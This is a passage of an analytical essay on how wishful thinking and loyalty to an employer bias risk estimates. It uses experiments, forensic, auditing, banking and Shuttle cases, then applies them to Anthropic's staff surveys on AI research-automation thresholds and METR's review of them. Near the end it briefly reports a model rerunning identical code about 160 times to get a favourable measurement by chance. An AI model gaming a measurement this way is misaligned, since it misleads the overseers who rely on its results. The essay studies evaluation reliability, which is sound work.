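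Participants correctly identified the patch's direction 72.3% of the time when that direction was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was linked to a shock. The researchers used this gap in accuracy as their measure of wishful thinking. The dangerous direction changed between trials, so a habit of answering "left" could not have produced the gap. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and tried other tasks.

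| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one patch | 60 | electric shock | 4.1 |
| Tilt of one patch | 221 | losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| Overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | losing £1 | 4.3 |
| Majority color among 100 dots | 407 | losing £1 | 8.5 |
| Tilt of one patch | 300 | losing £0.50 | about 14 |
| Tilt of one patch | 300 | failing to gain £0.50 | about −5 |

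The last two rows come from a single experiment in which both groups could expect to finish with £8. One group started with £16 and lost money on bad patterns, while the other started with nothing and gained money on good ones. Wishful thinking appeared only in the group that lost money. It reversed slightly in the other group, perhaps because some participants hedged by betting on the disappointing answer. This difference might explain why earlier experiments, most of which used prizes, found so little wishful thinking. It might also matter at an AI company, where staff who already count on a release date could experience a delay as a loss, though nobody has tested this.

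The evidence that people's beliefs changed, and not just what they reported, is fairly good. Participants in the shock experiment had no employer to please, and they were paid under a rule that rewarded honesty when they stated how confident they were. Their confidence shifted about as much as their answers. Some participants in the later experiments thought their answers affected their losses, but the 81% who understood that losses depended only on the pattern showed nearly the same bias.

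### What ambiguity and payment do

Engelmann and colleagues started from a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. In their model, the size of the wishful shift is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how unpleasant the shock is, q is the chance of receiving it after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is for the person to talk themselves out of believing what they saw, and it increases as the evidence becomes clearer. The model therefore predicts less wishful thinking when the evidence is clearer, the accuracy prize is larger or the threat is milder.

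Only the prediction about clarity held up well. In all four main experiments, people showed more wishful thinking when the patterns were harder. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest. Raising the accuracy prize from €1 to €20, or from £0.05 to £10, did not reliably shrink the gap in any of the four, even though people took longer to answer and reported concentrating more. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance.

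The dot task shows when payment can reduce wishful thinking. Participants had up to 40 seconds, which was enough time to count the dots. Among those who said they sometimes counted, the larger prize reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking at either prize, although there were only 36 of them. The researchers revised their model to fit these results. In the revised model, people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is, and money makes a difference only if it gets them to look more closely, which lowers the limit.

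Other studies mostly agree that paying people for accuracy does little to reduce the bias. Krizan and Windschitl found nearly the same effect on card predictions with accuracy incentives as without them (odds ratios of 2.09 and 2.31). Mayraz (2013) reported that people who would profit from a high asset price predicted higher prices than people who would profit from a low one, and that a large accuracy bonus did not reduce the difference. That result is uncertain because Engelmann and colleagues say a later study failed to replicate it and found pessimism instead.

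Ambiguous evidence leaves room for a comfortable answer, and evidence about AI catastrophe is ambiguous in nearly every respect. With no past cases, experts rely largely on tests. These measure a model's abilities rather than the harm someone might do with them, and a model that behaves well in a test may not do so after release. An expert usually has to combine several estimates based on such evidence. She might multiply the chances that the model has a dangerous ability, that someone tries to misuse it, that the safeguards fail, and that the attack then causes a catastrophe. If she lowers each number by a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%, her final estimate is 41% (0.8⁴) of what it should be, though none of the four changes would look unreasonable to a reviewer.

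More evidence doesn't always reduce this bias, because people can interpret it to favor the outcome they want. In an experiment by Klein, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-estimation contest. The prize made them more optimistic only if they had first seen the result of one round, which gave them something to interpret.

### Fear against hope

Both effects fit the same simple description. In Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, what a person would gain or lose from an event affects her belief as though it were evidence about whether the event will happen. One way to write this is

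biased odds = unbiased odds × e^(ψΔ)

where Δ is how much better off she would be if the event happened. It is negative for a catastrophe. If ψ is positive, she is an optimist and her estimate falls. If ψ is negative, she is a pessimist and it rises. Suppose the unbiased estimate is 0.2%. An optimist for whom the last term equals 1/4 will say 0.05%, and a pessimist for whom it equals 4 will say about 0.8%.

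This model doesn't fit the experiments very well. If it were right, a larger stake would produce a much larger bias, which Engelmann and colleagues did not find. And if ψ were simply a trait, a pessimist would raise her estimate whether or not anyone could prevent the harm, but in the orchard experiments, severity raised estimates mainly when someone could still act.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposes that people with a stake in an outcome overestimate its probability whether they want it or fear it, because they mistake their arousal for a sign that it is likely. Four studies supported this, one of them with soccer fans, but later attempts to replicate the effect have reportedly failed, so it remains unproven. If the explanation were right, a worried developer asked separately for the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of avoiding one might overestimate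 both. Her two answers would then add up to more than 100%, which the equivalent-questions test could detect.

The two lines of research differ in more than one way, so they support only an inference about when each of the opposed effects should dominate. The orchard volunteers judged a danger to a fictional child, and in the conditions where severity affected their estimates, someone could prevent it. Engelmann's participants faced a shock or a loss themselves and could do nothing about it. The pattern suggests that fear raises an estimate when a precaution is still possible, and that hope lowers it when the estimator can gain only comfort. Engelmann and colleagues left it to future research to test whether a chance to avert the loss would reduce wishful thinking.

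If the inference is right, a person's estimate should change after an irreversible release. While a developer can still withhold a model's weights, a worried engineer has a reason to err toward a high estimate of the risk. Once the weights are public, she can only live with the risk, and her estimate may fall even though she has learned nothing new.

Some evidence conflicts with this. When the pilot in Harris's story could not control where the bomb fell, people did not give lower estimates for the city than for the fields, although they may not have had strong hopes for strangers in a story. People also sometimes brace for bad news they can't prevent. Krizan and Windschitl describe students who thought they were more likely to receive an extra university bill if they were short of money. This kind of pessimism grows as the news gets closer. People have less reason to brace for a catastrophe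 with no date, but this is a guess.

An employee asked about the risk from her company's next model can act on that risk, but acting may delay a release she has worked toward for a year. Bad test results would therefore be unwelcome now, even if the catastrophe never came. If she thinks mainly about the catastrophe, caution raises her estimate while hope lowers it. If she thinks mainly about the delay, a false alarm becomes the worse error, so caution and hope both lower her estimate. The second case is more worrying because nothing offsets the bias.

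### Do experts escape it?

Experts know more than the people in these experiments, but people can become more optimistic as they learn more. Massey (2011) distinguishes between how well people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones and their tendency to be too hopeful about all of them. Experience may improve the first without reducing the second. An AI expert could correctly rank five models by danger and still underestimate the risk of all five.

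Massey followed football fans through a season in which they received plenty of feedback and rewards for accuracy. They were as overoptimistic about their favorite teams after four months as after four weeks. An AI expert seems unlikely to correct a similar bias, since she has no catastrophes to check her estimates against. But fans choose their team for the pleasure of supporting it, and few of them have a professional reason to be accurate.

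Direct evidence on professionals is thin. Krizan and Windschitl mention that investment managers tend to expect the outcomes they prefer, but this is only a correlation and has the same problem as the evidence from Roosevelt voters. None of the experiments described here tested AI researchers. Increasing losses fifty-fold, from ten pence to five pounds, had little effect, but the effect of much larger losses remains uncertain.

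People also differ a good deal in how prone they are to wishful thinking. When Engelmann and colleagues split each participant's trials into halves, the amount of wishful thinking in the two halves correlated at about 0.5. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, while others leaned toward pessimism. A small panel's average estimate could therefore depend on who sits on it, even if all its members have seen the same evidence.

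Experts also cannot assume that their colleagues will correct them. Seybert and Bloomfield found that when traders in laboratory markets bet heavily on outcomes they wanted, other traders overestimated how well informed they were and became more optimistic. Something similar might happen among AI developers if each company takes its competitors' releases as a sign that those competitors have examined the danger and found it small.

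## How professionals' estimates shift toward the side that employs them

Unlike most volunteers in the laboratory experiments on wishful thinking, professionals who estimate risks usually answer to someone, and that person often prefers a particular estimate. An *allegiance effect* is a shift in a professional's estimate toward the interest of the side that hired them. The best evidence for it comes from courtrooms, auditing, banking and spaceflight, not from AI companies.

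### Forensic experts who scored the same files

Some US states can confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after he has served his sentence, if a court finds him too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defense each hire psychologists to assess him. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that in real cases the opposing experts tend to score the same man in their own side's favor. This could happen even if being hired by one side doesn't change an expert's scores, because lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way.

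To separate the two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, that randomly assigned experts to a side. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two common risk assessment instruments in return for later scoring case files for an out-of-state agency at $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back three weeks later to do the scoring. Each first spent fifteen minutes with an attorney, who told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense.

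The agency did not exist, and everyone scored the same three offenders, taken from old cases with the names removed. Some also scored a fourth. Only four people detected the deception, and the researchers discarded their data.

A forensic psychologist's blog post, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), describes the script the attorney followed when playing each side. As a defense lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at future work if the consultation went well.

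The first instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), measures psychopathic traits on a scale from 0 to 40. The second, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending from facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions, with a maximum score of 12. On all three main cases, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher, on average, than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest standardized difference was d = 0.85, according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016). If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance effect.

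The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as if each pair had met at a trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3% of the time. Courts tend to treat a score of 30 or more as dangerous, so a six-point difference can decide whether a man is considered dangerous.

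Scores on the Static-99R shifted in the same direction, but less. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

### Why the subjective instrument shifted more

An expert can look up a man's previous convictions but must infer from hints in a file whether he is "superficially charming", and two honest readers may disagree. The PCL-R has 20 items worth up to two points each, so scoring just three borderline items one point differently creates a three-point gap. The evaluator with eight doubtful test runs had similar room for interpretation. This also fits the finding that wishful thinking grows as evidence becomes less clear.

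A study of experts who assessed interviews with child witnesses, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, suggests that allegiance to the employing side has more influence when the evidence is not blatantly bad. A sufficiently bad interview may look bad to both sides, so poor evidence is not always ambiguous.

A more objective instrument can also move the expert's discretion to a later step. A Static-99R score becomes a probability only when the expert chooses a comparison group and reports how often its members reoffended. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators whose reporting practices differed according to who usually hired them. Some choices, such as using reoffending rates from a high-risk group or over ten years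 instead of five, make the same score look more alarming. The evaluators weren't randomly assigned to clients, so the survey can't separate allegiance from selection, but it shows where evaluators have discretion. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides what a model's test score implies about real attacks.

### How strong the forensic evidence is

The average effect in the 2013 experiment was large, but the side an expert worked for was a poor predictor of that expert's score. For one offender, PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defense's. The researchers could not trace the effect to a few extreme participants, and neither experience nor attitudes toward sex offenders explained which experts were susceptible.

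The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it cannot show which side moved away from the evidence. Another weakness is that the attorney's scripted remark about a "select group" was both advocacy and a claim about how dangerous the offenders were. An expert who believed it had some reason to expect higher risk, but it should not have changed the scores for items in a particular man's file. The researchers argue that real cases influence experts more strongly, because experts may deal with an attorney for weeks and gather their own evidence.

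Later experiments have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe one team that produced an allegiance effect with letters from the prosecution or the defense, and another that failed to produce one with similar letters. In their own experiment, Otzipka and Volbert had 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany read about an alleged case of child sexual abuse, and randomly assigned each of them to the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court.

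Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups. But participants working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the other party. An allegiance effect can therefore appear in the supporting argument while the rating stays about the same. More than half the participants were students, and the experiment took place online, so their experience differed from meeting a lawyer who might offer more work.

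Selection still matters outside experiments because experts can choose whom they work for. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court, but 20% would refuse all such cases and 9% would work only for the defense or for the defense and the court. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Those who would work for the defense but not the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. An allegiance effect might then add to the leanings of experts who have already chosen a side.

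The participants in the 2013 experiment knew about allegiance effects but expected them in other people. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected inexperienced ones. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, surveyed experts have proposed willpower and introspection as remedies. Neither is likely to help much against a bias that people don't notice in themselves.

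### Auditors and their clients

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors and others who rely on them, but the company pays the auditors. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that they worked for the company they were auditing, and the others read that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it.

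Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). Each auditor judged five cases, so the averages were roughly 1.5 and 1.1 approvals.

The auditors also gave their own valuations. These favored the company more when the auditor worked for it, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper gives p = 0.081, although the F statistic printed beside it would imply about 0.046.) The shifts in approvals and valuations were nearly the same size, about 0.37 and 0.32 standard deviations, so the results don't show that employers affect approvals but not valuations.

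The approval rates were low compared with those in practice, where auditors approve the vast majority of accounts. Moore and his colleagues had deliberately chosen examples of aggressive accounting. The participants also had good reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. The difference between the groups appeared anyway, though it is less clear which group was biased. An auditor working for an investor may reject doubtful accounts because overpaying would be worse than missing a good deal, which is another example of asymmetric loss.

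### What people believe in private

The auditors' answers could have reflected what they believed or what they thought their role required. Moore and his colleagues ran two more experiments to examine this distinction, using members of the public instead of auditors. In each experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and one agent advising each of them. The buyer and seller then negotiated the price of a fictional company.

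After advising their client, each agent was asked for an impartial valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

| | Buyers' agents, private valuation | Sellers' agents, private valuation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |
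| Second agent experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million |

The agents were partly aware that their roles had shifted their valuations. In the first agent experiment, those working for sellers thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and those working for buyers thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million, which together explain about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. The agents were also overconfident. In the second experiment, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

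How agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, others earned more if their client got a good price, and others could receive up to $10 in future business from the client. Getting to know the client for a few minutes did not increase the bias either. Agents who never met their clients appeared less biased ($1.4 million toward the client's side, compared with $3.5 million for the rest), but that difference could have been due to chance.

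Moore and his colleagues conclude that people came to believe their partisan figures. This probably happens because someone who has spent half an hour thinking of reasons why a company is valuable will find those reasons easier to remember when asked for an impartial view. In an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their realizing it.

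The $3 reward was small, and an agent who had just recommended a price may have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter. Still, the private valuations suggest that anonymity alone would not remove this kind of bias.

### Banks whose estimates set their own capital

Banks' risk estimates can be compared with what later happened, because borrowers default all the time. None of these experiments allowed that comparison. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, explain that older international rules put loans in broad categories with fixed risk weights. Newer rules let a bank use its own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default and the likely size of the loss. A lower probability reduces the capital the bank must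 hold, so the bank gains from a low estimate as soon as the regulator accepts it.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the introduction of these rules in Germany in *The limits of model-based regulation*. The estimates that banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, which means five to ten more defaults per 1,000 loans than the models had predicted.

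Banks underestimated defaults on loans where their own estimates set their capital requirements. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study, found no such error for loans still under the traditional approach, where the bank's estimate did not set the requirement. This difference suggests that the incentive to underestimate, rather than a bad economy, explains the error, although the loans under the two approaches may also have differed in other ways.

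The shortfall might also come from models that were unintentionally too optimistic. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examines syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower and each estimates the probability that the borrower will default. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk for the same borrower. The relationship remained after adjustment for each bank's general tendency to report high or low estimates, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The paper puts the resulting difference in default probability at as much as one percentage point across a loan portfolio.

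Some banks seem to have known more than they reported. *The limits of model-based regulation* also describes banks charging higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based approach, even though the models rated those loans as safer. If the banks charged more because they expected more defaults, the people setting interest rates thought the loans were riskier than the models used to set capital requirements estimated. Similarly, Plosser and Santos found that the risk estimates of banks with little capital were less closely related to the prices of their loans.

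If so, the bank's reported estimate had diverged from its private belief, and an outsider might learn its real view from its prices. A similar record would not have helped with the agents in the valuation experiments, because they believed the biased figure.

### The Space Shuttle

In 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

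The estimates for the main engines alone were at least as far apart.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Estimates differed among engineers as well as between engineers and managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, gave an estimate more than thirty times lower than NASA's own engineers did. That fits an allegiance effect, but Rocketdyne's engineers may also have known things about the engine that led them to trust it.

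NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. But Challenger's loss prompted the inquiry, and hindsight may have raised the engineers' estimates. A fairer check uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, which included one loss despite the safety improvements NASA had made. At 1 in 100, the expected number of losses is 1.1, while at 1 in 100,000 the chance of even one is about 1 in 900.

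Near the end of the program, NASA analysts recalculated the risk using what they had since learned, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. By that account, an engineer who said 1 in 100 in the early 1980s was far closer than the managers but still underestimated the risk about tenfold. Even though the engineers worked near the hardware, they were too optimistic and did not know about failures that nobody had yet discovered.

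Feynman also found that NASA's safety criteria had gradually weakened. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a seal in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

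US aviation rules count a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. For the space shuttle's engines, NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. The new definition gave a better result without anyone changing a probability estimate. An AI developer can similarly clear a model by redefining a capability threshold.

### Motive, information or method

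People with different employers or jobs give different estimates, possibly because they want different answers, know different things, or calculate in different ways. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. For example, a better briefing would help a manager who has never heard about cracked blades, but one who would rather not believe in them may discount it.

We can't settle the matter from the Shuttle estimates, because the managers differed from the engineers in all three respects. Feynman suggested that NASA may have exaggerated its reliability to secure government funding, or that its managers may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The method of estimation clearly mattered too. The officer responsible for safety at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and thought a failure rate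 of 1 in 50 might be reasonable for mature rockets. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people, and preferred to rely on engineering judgment.

The experiments control better for differences in information and method. Everyone in the 2013 forensic study had the same files, training and instruments, so apart from anything the attorney's remarks conveyed, such differences can explain little of the gap. The syndicate data control for them only partly, since the banks lend to the same borrower but may know different things about it and use different models. However, a simple difference in models would not explain why the estimates vary with a bank's capital.

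Motive can also influence the choice of method. An expert who wants a high risk estimate can choose a high-risk comparison group and still do every later step of the calculation correctly. A useful check is whether people apply their method consistently when it gives an unwelcome answer. NASA officials refused to estimate the failure rate from the history of unmanned rockets, but they defended their own figure by citing the high success rate of past crewed missions. Feynman noticed this inconsistency, which is better evidence of motive than the size of the gap between managers' and engineers' estimates.

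### How close AI companies come

An AI company's risk assessors resemble the forensic experts. They know what their employer would prefer, they interpret ambiguous evidence, and a small shift in their estimate can change whether a model is judged to cross a threshold. Outside evaluators who hope for access to the next model have much the same incentive as the experts to whom the attorney hinted at future work. The company as a whole is more like the banks, which also benefit from the estimates they produce. A low default estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, and a finding that a model is below a capability threshold can spare a developer the cost of stronger safeguards.

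The Shuttle case also involved a launch schedule and a series of apparent successes. Similarly, a developer that has released five models without disaster may treat that record as evidence that the sixth is safe. Five successes are very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000, and even weaker if the sixth model is much more capable.

AI companies lack some of the checks that exposed these biases. A court usually hears from experts on both sides, so a judge can see that they disagree, but outsiders seldom have as much access to an unreleased model as its developer does. Bank supervisors can compare banks' estimates with thousands of defaults, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Even the early Shuttle flights produced eroded seals and cracked blades, which engineers could measure before the first Shuttle was lost.

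An AI researcher also has a reason for caution that the forensic experts did not have, because she could die in the catastrophe she is assessing, whereas a psychologist who underestimates an offender's risk will probably not be harmed by him. But she depends on the company for her salary and shares for years, much longer than the single short meeting after which the forensic experts shifted their scores.

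It's also less obvious which side she is on. She may feel loyal to her company, to a safety team that sees itself as a check on the company, or to the people the model could harm. An allegiance effect would lower her estimate in the first case and could raise it in the other two, so we can't correct her estimate by simply subtracting the shift found in these other professions. An error of half a percentage point may be modest for a bank loan, but it is five times the earlier example's release threshold (p* = 0.1%).

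## What AI company staff estimate when a model is waiting for release

When a developer judges its own model before release, much of the evidence is the experience of employees who have used the model for a short time. A second expert can't check that experience the way one could read the forensic experts' file. Anthropic has published the results of three surveys of such employees, in enough detail to show where bias could have entered.

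### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

Anthropic used to rely on tests to show that a model was below AI R&D-4, a threshold in its policy at the time. A model would cross it once it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. The company built sets of research tasks that any such model should be able to do. Failing them showed that a model hadn't reached the threshold, but a model that passed might still be far below it, because someone can finish every eight-hour task and be unable to run a project for a month. Once models stopped failing, the tests could no longer show whether they had reached the threshold.

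Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where any score below 0.6 would have shown that it had not reached the threshold. On another task, the model made a piece of code run 252 times faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to make it 200 times faster. The company therefore added a staff survey and warned that later assessments might have to depend more on expert judgment. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had passed so many of these tests that Anthropic decided to stop running one set.

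### Three surveys

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, estimated how much it raised their productivity, and said whether it could completely replace a junior researcher. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median productivity boost was below three times. Two people called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with serious caveats, but nobody thought it had crossed the threshold. The median boost was 100%, or two times, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times. A rule based on the mean would therefore not have ruled out the threshold, though the median is the better choice when a few answers are extreme.

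Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the survey of sixteen staff. This time the company included people from general research and infrastructure, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It conceded that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. It set no rule in advance for counting the answers, and said only that a model at the threshold should get many yes answers in most or all areas of research.

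Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely within three months, even with better *scaffolding* (the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps it on task). Three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had reason to, since several had contradicted themselves; some, for example, had also said that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. By Anthropic's account, all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16. Yet elsewhere in the same document it says that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding.

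In April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had in February, but did not hold one.

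| Model | Staff surveyed | Rule for ruling out the threshold | First answers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | fewer than half say yes, and median boost below 3× | 2 "near-complete" replacement, 0 threshold crossed | none described |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, wider mix | none | 11 unlikely, 3 likely within three months, 2 already possible | the five higher answers |
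| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | none described | 1 already possible, 4 at 50% within three months | none |

Staff's first answers hardly changed between the last two models, with 31% giving one of the higher answers for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview. The headline results went from none of 16 to five of 18, but this apparent jump comes from the follow-up. The samples are too small to show a trend either way.

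The survey also mattered less by April. Anthropic relied mainly on a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked, to conclude that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The company admits that the basis for this judgment is hard to show outsiders. It gave some examples of the model's failures, including one in which the model reran identical code about 160 times, mostly to get a favorable measurement by chance. But staff found these examples by searching internal complaints, so the examples don't show how often the model fails. The officer who made the judgment also helps decide on deployment.

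By then the survey question no longer matched the threshold. A new version of the policy had dropped the entry-level researcher standard. A model now met the threshold if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Someone could think that Mythos Preview was as good as an entry-level researcher and still think it fell well short of both conditions.

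### What a yes would have cost

The rules in force make it less likely that Anthropic used the February follow-up to talk its staff out of an answer that would have held up a release. A model at AI R&D-4 needed two safeguards: a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptably low. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a case for every later frontier model that was more capable, so that its compliance would not depend on difficult judgments near the threshold. It was therefore already committed to writing one for Opus 4.6, whatever the sixteen people said.

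Perhaps few respondents had this in mind. The survey's statement of purpose made the survey sound like part of the release decision. The company also had interests that its policy doesn't mention. Announcing that a model can replace researchers would alarm regulators but might please investors, so it isn't clear which answer would have served the company better.

### METR's objections

METR reviewed the argument in May 2026 and objected to the survey's coarse answer scale and the heading above the crucial question. It also objected to the title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the opening statement of purpose, which it thought might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. It criticized the follow-up because employees may feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form.

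METR rated its objections about pressure as less serious than some of its others. It classed the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, meaning that they were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. The issues it called significant were the coarse answer scale, its doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, and a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research. METR replied that an AI system that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results could speed up progress enormously even if humans still chose the direction.

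METR said it had no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. This limited assurance is the only outside evidence on whether the employees were pressured, and it favors Anthropic.

Another significant issue raised in the original review was that Anthropic counted one of the five employees among the sixteen noes, even though that person had never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different." The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR left this issue out of a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report, but it recommends that readers use the original. The error made the model look slightly safer than the answers indicated. A single error in the convenient direction is weak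 evidence of bias, since half of all careless errors would go that way.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. So the company's conclusion was probably right, but METR's agreement isn't evidence that the survey was reliable.

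### Checking only the unwelcome answers

A one-sided follow-up can distort a survey's results even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose that 4 of the 16 people think a replacement is likely and 12 think it unlikely, but three people misread the question, so that one of the 4 answers "unlikely" and two of the 12 answer "likely". The company then sees five high answers and eleven low ones, as Anthropic did.

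If it questions nobody, it reports five people, which is one too many. If it questions only those five, it corrects two mistakes and reports three, which is one too few. If it questions everyone, it corrects all three mistakes and reports the correct number, four. However carefully it questions the five, it can't find the mistake among the other eleven. The evaluator who reran her test only after an alarm had the same problem.

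Anthropic can partly defend itself. Someone who pictured an easier threshold and still answered "unlikely" would say the same about the harder one, so picturing too easy a threshold can only produce answers that are too high. But someone who pictured a harder threshold, such as replacing a senior researcher, would have given an answer that was too low. Anthropic's other explanation was that some people became more pessimistic on reflection, but some of the eleven might have become more optimistic if anyone had asked them to reflect.

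### What none of sixteen can establish

Leave the follow-up aside and suppose that all sixteen had said no at once. If a fraction f of all such staff believe that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, the chance that sixteen people picked at random include none of them is (1 − f)^16. That chance falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

About 17% of these employees could hold the view, and one survey in twenty of this size would still find nobody who did. That figure rises to 18% if only fifteen answers are valid, and to 26% if the missing respondent meant yes. The first answers, five of sixteen, are compatible with between 11% and 59% of the staff holding the view. All of these figures assume a random sample, which Anthropic did not draw.

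The 17% is the share of employees who think the model can do the job, not the probability that it can, because those employees might all be wrong. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from this figure, an analyst would need to know how often such employees are right and how likely a model with this ability is to cause one.

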